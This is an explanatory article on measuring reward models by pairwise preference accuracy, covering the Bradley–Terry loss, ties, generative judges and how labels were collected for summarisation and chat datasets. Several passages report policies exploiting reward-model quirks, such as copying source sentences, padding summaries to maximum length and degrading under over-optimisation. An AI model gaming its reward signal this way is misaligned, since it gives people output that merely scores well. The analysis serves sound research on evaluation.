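# Pairwise preference accuracy: measuring how well reward models match human choices

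## What a reward model is and what the accuracy score counts

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for responses that people would prefer. Developers of language models (programs that write text in answer to a prompt) use these numbers as a stand-in for human judgement when they train a system or pick among its answers. To build a reward model, they collect comparisons in which a person, called a labeller, sees two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. The preferred one is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons held back from training in which the model gives the chosen response the higher score.

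Reward models exist because nobody knows how to write a formula for what makes an answer good, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a missing loss function (the quantity that training tries to make small), with preference data as the substitute. Summarisation researchers had long used ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with that of one written by a person, but critics complained that it tracked human judgement poorly. Comparing answers is also much easier than writing them, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject. Someone who could not write a good answer can often still pick the better of two.

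*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) set out the procedure in a still recognisable form. The team started with a language model that could already summarise Reddit posts, sampled pairs of summaries from it and from other sources, and had labellers choose between them. They trained a reward model on those choices, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the summariser so that its output scored higher with the reward model. The model being adjusted is called the policy, and the whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted from the score a penalty that grew as the policy drifted from its starting point, partly to keep it from producing text unlike anything the reward model had seen in training. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time,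 against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only been trained to imitate human examples.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. In both uses, the scores replace the labellers' judgments, and no one checks them for errors.

### From choices to scores

Labellers supply choices, while the policy needs scores. The bridge between them is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give every item a positive strength p, and let item i beat item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). An item three times as strong as its rival then wins three times out of four. A neural network can output any number, negative ones included, so reward modellers write each strength as e raised to a score r. For a prompt x and responses y₁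 and y₂, dividing top and bottom by the first strength gives

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The margin is the difference between the two scores. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance of preference, a margin of 1 means 73%, and a margin of 4 means 98%.

Training looks for the scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm of that probability and flipping its sign gives the loss for one comparison:

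loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) = log( 1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)) ).

The training program averages this over the dataset and adjusts the network to reduce the average. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The network is usually a language model with one extra layer on top, which outputs a single number for the whole response.

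The formula uses only the margin between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves the probability and the loss unchanged. The added amount can differ from one prompt to the next, so a score of 3 for a poem and 2 for tax advice does not mean that the poem is better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also warns against reading a single score as the probability that a response is correct. The formula doesn't set a zero point, so anyone who wants one has to choose it. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

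According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Bradley–Terry model assumes that preferences never run in a circle, that one number captures everything that matters, that only the difference between scores affects the odds, and that it makes no difference who the labeller is. Real labellers often violate these assumptions. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the model a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

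### Pairwise accuracy

For N comparisons, the definition is

accuracy = (1/N) × the number of comparisons in which r(chosen) > r(rejected).

Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* calls pairwise preference accuracy "preference agreement" and describes it as the oldest way of evaluating reward models. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark made for comparing reward models, counts a comparison as a win if the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. Accuracy is the percentage of wins.

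The inequality is strict, so a tie counts as wrong. A model that gave every response the same score would get 0%, while one that scored at random would get about 50%. A model at 75% is therefore only halfway from chance to a perfect score. The chance level is lower when there are more than two responses to choose from. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly puts one correct response among three wrong ones, which lowers it to 25%. Models can also score far below chance. On one adversarial set of 92 pairs in the original RewardBench, a model got 17.4%, so it had picked up something that consistently favored the wrong answer.

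Other rules for equal scores are in use. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, count a tie as correct when the two responses really are equally good, and as an error otherwise. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, proposed the same treatment for automatic measures of translation quality:

accuracy with ties = (pairs ranked correctly + pairs tied in both sets of scores) / all pairs.

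Expert raters gave equal scores to 53% of the English–German pairs, mostly because neither translation had an error, so the rule gives a measure credit for recognising such ties. The rule makes no difference to a test set in which every comparison has a chosen and a rejected response, because the labels contain no ties.

### Five comparisons worked through

The example below shows invented reward model scores for five held-out comparisons. Each probability is the one the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to the labeller's choice.

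| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Probability | Correct? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 88% | yes | 0.127 |
| Cover letter | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 73% | yes | 0.313 |
| Poem | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 52% | yes | 0.644 |
| Birthday message | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 48% | no | 0.744 |
| Drug dose | −1.0 | 3.0 | −4.0 | 2% | no | 4.018 |

Three of the five are correct, so accuracy is 60%. The average loss is 5.847 / 5, or 1.169.

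The model gives the two versions of the birthday message almost the same score, with the wrong one slightly higher. For the drug dose, it scores the wrong answer much higher. Each counts as one error in the accuracy figure, but the drug dose accounts for more than two-thirds of the total loss.

Either measure can also change while the other stays nearly the same. If the birthday message had a margin of +0.1, accuracy would rise to 80%, but the average loss would fall only from 1.169 to 1.149. If instead the drug-dose error had a margin of −0.1, the loss would fall by more than half, to 0.515, and accuracy would stay at 60%. A model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.693 (the logarithm of 2). On the loss it was trained to minimize, the model in the table therefore does worse than one that has learned nothing, although its accuracy is above chance.

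The loss carries more information than accuracy does. Accuracy is still useful, mostly because it allows comparisons between models whose scores are on quite different scales. Doubling every score, for example, changes the loss but not the ranking, so accuracy stays the same. Accuracy also works for systems that produce no scores.

### Getting a choice out of a judge

A scalar reward model, the kind described so far, scores the two responses separately, and the response with the higher score counts as its choice. Some language models also yield a score, although they weren't built to do so. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the implied score of a response is how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model does. Calculating this score requires both models. When Lambert and colleagues left out the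 starting model, the average accuracy of Mixtral, a DPO model, fell from 82.2% to 64.2%.

A generative judge is a language model that states in text which response is better. The prompt typically contains both responses and asks for a verdict of A, B or, in some versions, a tie. The grader then checks the verdict against the label. Some judges are also trained using this check. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the dominant training method as a reward of 1 when the verdict matches the label and 0 when it does not, so accuracy is both the training target and the evaluation measure.

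Language models tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so evaluators commonly ask them to compare each pair twice, with the order swapped. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, and *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which evaluates judges of websites, both average the two results. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which uses a judge to pick the best of several solutions, accepts a verdict only if both orders agree and otherwise chooses at random. Both rules give the same accuracy on average. For example, a judge that always picks the first response would average 50% under either rule.

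The other way to use a generative judge is to have it rate each response separately and take the higher-rated one as its choice. Ratings come in a few round values, so ties are common, whereas they are rare with scalar models. Deutsch and colleagues found that a measure that uses GPT-4 to rate translations tied 69.6% of English–German pairs, compared with 0.7% for a measure that outputs decimals.

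The rule for scoring such ties can change the result considerably, so a generative judge's accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing that rule. *SESSE* (2026) tests a method that breaks a judgement into several votes for A or B, and reports accuracy only on pairs where the votes did not tie. With a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, as the judge, 21.3% of pairs tied and accuracy on the rest was 66.3%. Accuracy over all pairs would be 63% if each tie counted as half a point, and 52% if ties counted as errors. The excluded pairs can also be harder to judge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked for an overall verdict, it was right on 94.5% of the pairs where its votes had favoured one side and 69.5% of the pairs where they had tied.

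### What the score may stand for

A reward model's accuracy of, say, 75% measures only its agreement with these particular labels, though people also take such a figure to measure its agreement with people in general or its fitness for training a policy. Later sections test whether agreement with the labels implies agreement with people in general, and whether agreement with people in general leads to a well-trained policy.

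How often a reward model agrees with the labels also depends on where the labels came from. Most pairs in RewardBench have a checkable reason for the label, such as a bug in the rejected code, and the paper acknowledges that it lacked human preference data for most of them. Under the same scoring rule, the top model in its 2024 results got 97.3% on the reasoning pairs and 74.3% on a group of older test sets, which consist largely of human preferences.

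Agreement with people in general is a larger claim, because a label records what one person chose on one occasion. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that labellers judge under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, and that two reasonable labellers may disagree. If a second labeller had picked the other birthday message in the table, the same model's accuracy would have been 80%. Lambert asks whether the choices of paid labellers carry over to the people who use the product.

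Accuracy is an even less direct measure of how well a reward model will train a policy, and Lambert calls it "a proxy for a proxy". The policy writes its own responses, which may look nothing like the test pairs, and reinforcement learning responds to how far apart two scores are as well as which is higher. Training will push a policy much harder towards a bad drug-dose answer that scores four points above a good one than towards the slightly worse birthday message. Margins can also be too small. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly if its scores for the policy's likely responses are too close together.

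## Collecting comparisons of summaries

The 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues set the pattern for later work on human preferences. It is still worth reading closely because the team documented how it collected its labels and checked how reliable they were. Much of the procedure was a response to an earlier OpenAI project that several of the same people had finished the year before, and that had not gone as they hoped.

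### What went wrong in 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Freelancers from the labelling company Scale AI saw a text with four candidate summaries and picked the best one. For Reddit posts, they had a few lines of written instructions, which described a good summary as one that is useful, gets the important points right and makes sense on its own, and a bad summary as one that includes information that isn't in the text.

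After 60,000 such labels, the freelancers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts. But the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. The freelancers also preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human summary 97% of the time.

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for why labellers favoured copying. First, copied sentences are usually true, and nobody had told the labellers to penalise copying. The researchers found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries in the copying style accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model that had only imitated human examples. Second, checking whether a sentence appears in the text is quick, so a labeller who checked little else could work fast.

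Agreement rates were also low. With four options, two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time. On Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two labellers 46%, and a researcher and a labeller 38%. (The main text reports 46% for researcher-labeller pairs, but the appendix reports that figure for pairs of labellers.) The labellers may have shared a standard that the researchers did not, but the margins of error, 2 points for pairs of labellers and 5 for mixed pairs, are too wide to be sure.

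Poor labels were harder to catch in time because the team collected labels online, meaning that people judged the policy's newest summaries while it was still training. Scale AI tested its freelancers using questions with known answers, but by the time it identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels had already gone into the reward model. The researchers concluded that they should instead label a batch of summaries, train on it, and then sample a new batch.

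They had already given up on ratings from 1 to 10 because two good labellers often used the scale differently, and scores drifted during training as people got used to the policy's changing output.

### The posts and the pairs

For the 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues began with a public collection of about 3 million Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). They removed duplicates, follow-ups to earlier posts, posts on subjects such as suicide, and posts from forums that a general reader might not understand. They also removed posts over 512 tokens, the word fragments that language models read, which left 287,790. They then kept only the 123,169 posts whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long.

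Summary length was limited because longer summaries can cover more. If the policy wrote longer summaries than the Reddit authors, labellers might prefer them just because they were longer. Keeping the two length ranges close made it possible to correct for length afterwards. The filter did not select by subject, and about two-thirds of the remaining posts are about relationships.

News articles were more commonly used to test summarisers, but there labellers again preferred the first three sentences to the human summaries. This time the team looked into why. In 20 of 143 cases, labellers strongly preferred the opening sentences, and the team found that their reasons made sense. Thirteen of those human summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. They had been written as "highlights" for readers who had already seen the headline. So at least on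 news, the labellers of 2019 may have been more careful than they seemed.

The summaries came from the Reddit authors, supervised models (trained only to imitate human examples), best-of-n sampling, and policies trained with reinforcement learning. In each round, the team labelled a batch of comparisons, retrained the reward model on all the labels so far, used that model to produce better summaries, and put some of those into the next batch. The researchers had no systematic plan for which sources to pair, and admit that they chose what seemed best at the time.

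"Learning to summarize from human feedback" was released with 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, along with its evaluation data. Adding up the counts the paper lists for the final reward model, about 44% of the comparisons pair a Reddit author's summary with a machine's, and about 41% pair two samples from the same machine source. Fewer than a quarter include a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, although the reward model would later have to score that kind of text.

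### Training and watching the labellers

Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they themselves would judge to be good, based on how faithfully it would convey the post to someone who could read only the summary. They could not make tens of thousands of comparisons on their own, so they hired labellers to reproduce their judgement.

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that about 80 contractors judged the summaries. OpenAI recruited them through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, so they had one less reason to hurry.

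Before hiring most of the labellers, the researchers did many comparisons themselves and argued over their disagreements with a few early labellers. They drafted the instructions only after this. New recruits went through paid training on a shared set of examples, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept recruits who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers' choices often enough.

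The instructions list six qualities, with the weightier ones generally nearer the top:

- **Essence:** whether the summary represents the post well.
- **Clarity:** whether a reader can follow it easily.
- **Accuracy:** whether its information matches the post.
- **Purpose:** whether it does the same job as the post, such as asking for advice.
- **Conciseness:** whether it is short and to the point.
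- **Style:** whether it reads like the post.

They give no rule for trading one quality against another, and tell labellers to pick this up through practice and feedback.

For each comparison, the labeller first read the two summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. Someone who has just read the post tends to fill in gaps without noticing, so this step exposed ambiguities in the summaries. The labeller then read the post and rated the pair on a nine-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. The reward model's training loss used only which summary the labeller preferred, not how confident they were.

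The researchers monitored labellers throughout. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could compare labellers with one another. The researchers also answered some questions themselves, showed labellers where they had disagreed, and discussed hard cases in a chat room and on video calls. They dismissed the weakest performers. Most batches included comparisons between a supervised model's summary and the Reddit author's, to check whether standards were shifting over time. The preference rate on these comparisons stayed about constant.

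All this took thousands of hours of labelling and a good deal of the researchers' own time. Because the researchers recruited, trained and retained labellers for agreeing with them, they should expect the labellers to agree. The agreement rates are therefore good evidence that the training worked, but weak evidence that Reddit readers in general would choose the same summaries. Of the 21 labellers who answered a survey about themselves, three-quarters were American or Filipino.

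### How often people agreed

On summaries written by one of the supervised models, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Both figures leave out comparisons where someone expressed indifference.

It looks odd that the researchers should agree with their labellers more than with one another. The simplest explanation is chance. The standard errors are 2 and 4 points, so a gap of 4 points means little. But the result is possible even without sampling error, because agreement between two researchers suffers from the mistakes of both. Suppose each researcher picks the better summary 84% of the time, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

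0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16 = 73%.

A steadier labeller, who picks the better summary 90% of the time, would agree with a researcher more often than that:

0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 77%.

The labellers were probably not steadier than the researchers. If they were as steady as this second explanation requires, two labellers should agree with each other 82% of the time, but the appendix reports that they agreed only 69% of the time on summaries from the same model. Chance is the more likely cause, perhaps along with differences in which comparisons each group shared.

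The 77% also covers only part of the data. Across the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimate that labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time and with each other 72% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same reinforcement-learned policy, sampled with a setting that makes the output more random. The easiest were between a supervised model's summary and the Reddit author's.

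In one of the hard cases, a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 wrote that she was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law, and that her bridal party was hard to organise. One summary mentioned both problems but wrongly described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but mentioned only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one.

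Researchers also found it hard to agree with each other, matching on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still bought only one label for most comparisons, so that its budget would cover more of them.

Stiennon and colleagues tried two ways of removing the worst of these uneven labels, and neither made the reward model more accurate. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Dropping the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

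They do not explain why, but a simple model of random mistakes makes it less surprising. If a label is right with probability p, the information it carries is roughly proportional to (2p − 1)². A label that is right 85% of the time scores 0.49, and one that is right 65% of the time scores 0.09. The weaker label therefore carries about a fifth as much information. Discarding such labels would help only if their errors leaned consistently in one direction, as they seem to have done in 2019.

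The team chose its reward model using only the validation labels that labellers had given with high confidence. For each labeller, it set the cutoff at the confidence level above which it expected 80% agreement with the researchers. Accuracy on a set filtered this way will tend to be higher than accuracy on all the labels, because the filter removes many of the close comparisons.

### How accurate the reward models were

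The team trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of validation accuracy, and each doubling of the model's size added about 1.8. At those rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons (three doublings) adds a little over 3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest (more than six doublings) adds about 11. These results are from 2020, so the accuracy levels are a poor guide to what a current model could achieve with the same data.

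Stiennon and colleagues compared the reward models with people by measuring how often each predictor agreed with a labeller's choice. They took both summaries in a pair from the same summariser, so a predictor could not do well just by recognising which summariser was better.

| Summaries compared | Another labeller | 6.7B reward model | 1.3B reward model | Longer summary | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
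| Reddit, 1.3B supervised model | 68.6% | 70.8% | 65.8% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Reddit, 6.7B supervised model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 67.5% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Reddit, 6.7B policy trained on human feedback | 60.4% | 62.3% | 57.4% | 55.8% | 49.9% |
| News, 6.7B supervised model | 66.9% | 66.5% | 64.8% | 62.4% | 55.2% |

In every row, the larger reward model does about as well as a second labeller. Its accuracy is more than 7 points lower on summaries from the policy trained on human feedback than on those from the 6.7B supervised model, but people also agree less about the policy's summaries. The accuracy of ROUGE, which measures word overlap, falls to about chance on the policy's summaries.

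The news result drew attention because the reward model had trained only on comparisons of Reddit summaries. It agreed with labellers on 66.5% of news pairs, almost the same as the 66.9% rate at which labellers agreed with each other. However, the rate between labellers has a standard error of 4.3 points, so the true gap could be larger. A later section works out how agreement between labellers limits the best possible score.

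Length is a bigger worry. On news, a rule that always picks the longer summary would have scored 62.4%, so the reward model beat it by only about 4 points. On the supervised models' Reddit summaries its lead was 13 to 16 points. The result shows that the model carried something over from Reddit to news, but a preference for longer text could account for much of it. (The main text gives 62.4% as the smaller reward model's accuracy on news, where the appendix has 64.8%. The appendix assigns 62.4% to the length rule.)

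### Edited summaries and the length test

The team also built pairs that differed in one known way, because accuracy on ordinary pairs doesn't show what a reward model is responding to. In some pairs, they swapped the roles of the people in a summary so that, for example, the person who had been left became the one who left. The 6.7B model preferred the original 97.2% of the time and the 1.3B model 92.9%. The two versions have nearly the same words and length, so the models must have picked up something about who did what to whom.

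The models did less well on other tests. The team took summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and made them worse by adding "What should I do?" to the end, since those posts don't ask for advice. The 1.3B model preferred the original only 34.3% of the time. It had trained mostly on posts about relationships, many of which do ask for advice, so it may have learned to associate the question with good summaries. The 6.7B model got 74.5% right. But on a test that compared a post's title with the same title written twice, the 6.7B model scored 58.4% and the 1.3B model 84.6%.

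In one test, labellers improved existing summaries while changing as little as possible. Other labellers then chose between the two versions without knowing which had been edited. They preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the 6.7B reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time.

The 6.7B model falls short of people only on edits that shortened the summary. When an improvement made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time and the model 62.6% of the time. (An appendix table gives slightly different figures, 76.2% and 66.0%.) When the improvement made the summary longer, the model preferred it 89.2% of the time and people 88.6%, according to the same table. The averages in that table imply that about three-quarters of the edits added length, so the shortfall has little effect on the overall score.

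The labels are a likely source of the bias. OpenAI reports that its labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and that, as a result, the policies learned to write up to the maximum length allowed. People preferred the 6.7B policy's summaries to the Reddit authors' in 70% of comparisons, or 65% after correcting for length.

The 24-to-48-token limit did not prevent this, because it applied only to the Reddit authors' summaries, not to everything labellers compared. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, found summaries of up to 169 tokens in the released comparisons. The median chosen summary had 32 tokens and the median rejected one 30. A reward model can exploit even a difference this small if it runs through the whole dataset. Such a bias matters more once a policy is trained against the score, and the 2020 team found that optimizing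 too hard against its reward model eventually made the summaries worse.

### What later researchers did with the data

The released comparisons became a standard test bed. Huang and colleagues used them for an open reproduction of the 2020 study with the Pythia family of language models, and again found that larger reward models were more accurate. They also found that the training portion contains 47 different pairings of summary sources, while the validation portion contains 241, many of them absent from training. Validation accuracy therefore partly measures how well a reward model judges unfamiliar summarisers, which they give as the reason it was lower than training accuracy.

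The downloadable data contains more than 64,832 comparisons. Huang and colleagues trained on 92,858. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) note in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that the training file includes a batch that the original team did not list as training data. After adding the validation files and excluding some data, they had 177,467 comparisons covering 21,462 posts and 81 sources of summaries.

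Bakshi and colleagues asked whether one Bradley–Terry scale fits every kind of pair. Their evidence from votes on chatbots suggested that people separate closely related chatbots more sharply than the formula predicts, and two samples from one policy are about as closely related as two texts can be. In the full summarisation data, choices between two such samples were 1.17 times as decisive, on the log-odds scale, as choices between a human summary and a machine summary with the same gap in quality. But the ratio fell to 1.02 in the training file alone, and labellers had been less confident on same-policy pairs than the gap in quality would predict. The question remains open, and it has some practical importance because about two-fifths of the original training comparisons are between samples from the same policy.

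Buying one label per comparison also limits how others can use the data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed the share of people who preferred each summary, which a single label cannot show, so it discarded every comparison with fewer than two labels and used the small remainder. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), a study of which training comparisons to remove, cut the data to about 8,500 pairs to reduce computation and dropped the Reddit posts. A reward model trained without the posts cannot check a summary against its source, so its accuracy is not comparable with the 2020 figures, even though the labels are the same.

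New human judgements of Reddit summaries have tended to come from much smaller studies. *HAEPO* (2025), which compares three ways of training a policy, recruited 40 participants through social media and acquaintances, fewer than the 60 hoped for. Each questionnaire went to eight participants and showed six summaries per post without identifying the systems that wrote them. This may be enough data to compare three training methods, but it is far too little to train a reward model.

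Others have replaced the labellers with a language model. Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare their policies' summaries with the Reddit authors', and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 for a similar task. The 2026 prompt describes a good summary as precise and concise, without unimportant details. The 2020 labellers had conciseness fifth on their list and tended to prefer longer summaries, so a policy that learned their preferences could score lower with GPT-5.1 because its summaries are longer.

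## Collecting comparisons of chat answers and other outputs

A labeller comparing two summaries can check both against the original post. Chat requests rarely come with a source text, and they range from poems to database queries, so the collector has more to decide about who is qualified to judge, what labellers see, and which ratings they can give. Lambert calls the design of the labelling screen "more of an art than a science", because few people have studied how small changes to it affect the results.

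### Who labels

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They chose people who did well on a test of how well they could spot harmful text and how sensitive they were to different groups' preferences. A team this small can learn detailed instructions and ask questions in a shared chat room. But the contractors mostly worked on requests that other people had written, so they had to guess what those people wanted.

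Anthropic gave its labellers much more freedom. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited crowdworkers who chatted with a model, chose between two replies at each turn, and decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. The researchers picked workers for the quality of their writing, not for how well their choices agreed with anyone else's. They hoped the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lighter checking, though roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts, and workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work.

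Some questions need specialists to judge the answers. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the chip maker NVIDIA paid for more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions to label 40,476 pairs of responses. Those who judged science questions had a relevant degree, those who judged code had worked as software engineers, and those who judged responses in languages other than English were fluent in them. All annotators could search the web but could not use a language model.

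In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to rate hypotheses that language models had written from puzzles in the researchers' own preprints. The invitations covered 121,640 preprints. Each scientist saw five hypotheses and rated them from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. After a comprehension test and the removal of careless answers, 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists remained. The scientists knew the subject as well as almost anyone, but they were not neutral, because they knew that the hypotheses came from AI and were more willing to pursue ones that resembled their own.

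Users can also judge answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where visitors type any request, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote before seeing the models' names. The site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and more than 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). These labellers know what they meant by the request, and they receive only free access to the models in return. But nobody trains them, and Chiang and colleagues expect that most are hobbyists and researchers. Volunteers built Open Assistant, an earlier dataset with contributions from 13,500 people in 35 languages, but Wang and colleagues consider its quality low because it had few controls.

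The table shows how often people agreed in the studies that report a percentage.

| Data | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | two labellers who produced training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | two labellers who did not | 77.3% |
| Anthropic | a researcher and a crowdworker | about 63% |
| Chatbot Arena | a voter and an expert | 72.8% to 83.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | two experts | 79.4% to 89.8% |
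| Conference papers, from Bao and colleagues | two reviewers | 61.0% |

These rates depend heavily on which pairs people saw. The Arena experts, who were graduate students, rejudged 160 votes in which GPT-4-Turbo had faced one of two weaker models, and nearly everyone tended to prefer GPT-4-Turbo. Against Llama-2-13B, voters chose it 81.2% of the time and one of the experts 89.4%. Ignoring ties, two people who favoured it that often, but independently of each other, would agree on

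0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 75%

of the pairs. The voters and this expert actually agreed on 72.8%, which is therefore weak evidence that they saw the same merits in individual answers. The two experts agreed on 89.8% of the same pairs, well above the 79% that this calculation gives for them.

Ouyang and colleagues also measured how well a reward model predicts the choices of new labellers. They divided their labellers into five groups, trained on data from four and tested on the fifth. Pairwise accuracy was 69.6% on the new group, compared with 72.4% on the labellers who had supplied the training data. The drop is small, but all the labellers had passed the same test and followed the same instructions.

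### Where the prompts and responses come from

Real requests are the obvious choice of prompt, but few people typed instructions into GPT-3 at first, so Ouyang and colleagues had labellers write some. Of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model, 6,623 came from labellers and 26,584 from customers trying out early versions of InstructGPT. The team took no more than 200 prompts from any one customer and put all of each customer's prompts in either the training or the test data. More than 96% of the data was in English.

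Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own prompts. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any task they liked and produced about 118,000 comparisons. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful replies, chose the more harmful of each pair, and continued the conversation from that reply, producing about 44,000 comparisons. The harmlessness data therefore had a thorough record of bad behaviour but fewer examples of a model handling a provocation well. Bai and colleagues came to think this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to have users pick the better reply.

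The choice of responses also limits what researchers can learn about people's preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model only produces secular replies, collecting more labels will not reveal this difference.

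To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among responses written to reflect different values. They also gave the same prompts to 21 language models. The models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that matched only 41% of people's preferences. When the researchers sampled four answers from one model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. When they instead asked a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", this rose to 60%.

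They used this method to build Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries. An earlier multi-country dataset, PRISM, recruited a demographically balanced group and focused on conversations about values, but sampled its responses from 21 models in the usual way. Zhang and colleagues found that standard training methods could not learn traditional or security-minded preferences from it. *PLURAL* (2026), a newer multi-country dataset, also criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries. So varied labellers are not enough if the responses are all alike, and varied responses are presumably not enough without varied labellers.

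### Two responses or a ranking

Reading a prompt takes time, so it is tempting to get more than one comparison out of it. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine responses and asked for a ranking. Each of K responses can be paired with K − 1 others, and counting this way includes every pair twice, so a ranking gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. Nine responses give 36 and four give 6. If a labeller ranks four responses A, B, C, D from best to worst, the comparisons are:

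- A over B, A over C and A over D
- B over C and B over D
- C over D

The six comparisons from a ranking of four responses provide less information than six separate judgments. If the labeller misreads A and puts it last instead of first, three of the six labels flip together. Some labels also follow from others, since anyone who ranks A over B and B over C must rank A over C. Four responses can be ordered in only 24 ways, while six independent choices have 2⁶ = 64 possible outcomes. Ziegler and colleagues had their labellers pick only the best of four responses, which settles just the three comparisons that involve the winner.

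Ties aside, InstructGPT's 33,207 training prompts gave at least 199,000 comparisons. Treating these as independent would make any margin of error too narrow. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together for training, each response in a ranking of K appeared in K − 1 separate updates, and the reward model overfitted (learned its training examples too closely) after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing each ranking as a unit and averaging the usual Bradley–Terry loss over all its pairs. The reward model then scores each response only once, which saves computation, and a ranking of nine counts no more than a ranking of four. Bao and colleagues took a similar precaution when they turned each scientist's ratings into pairs for their test set, leaving out any comparison implied by two others.

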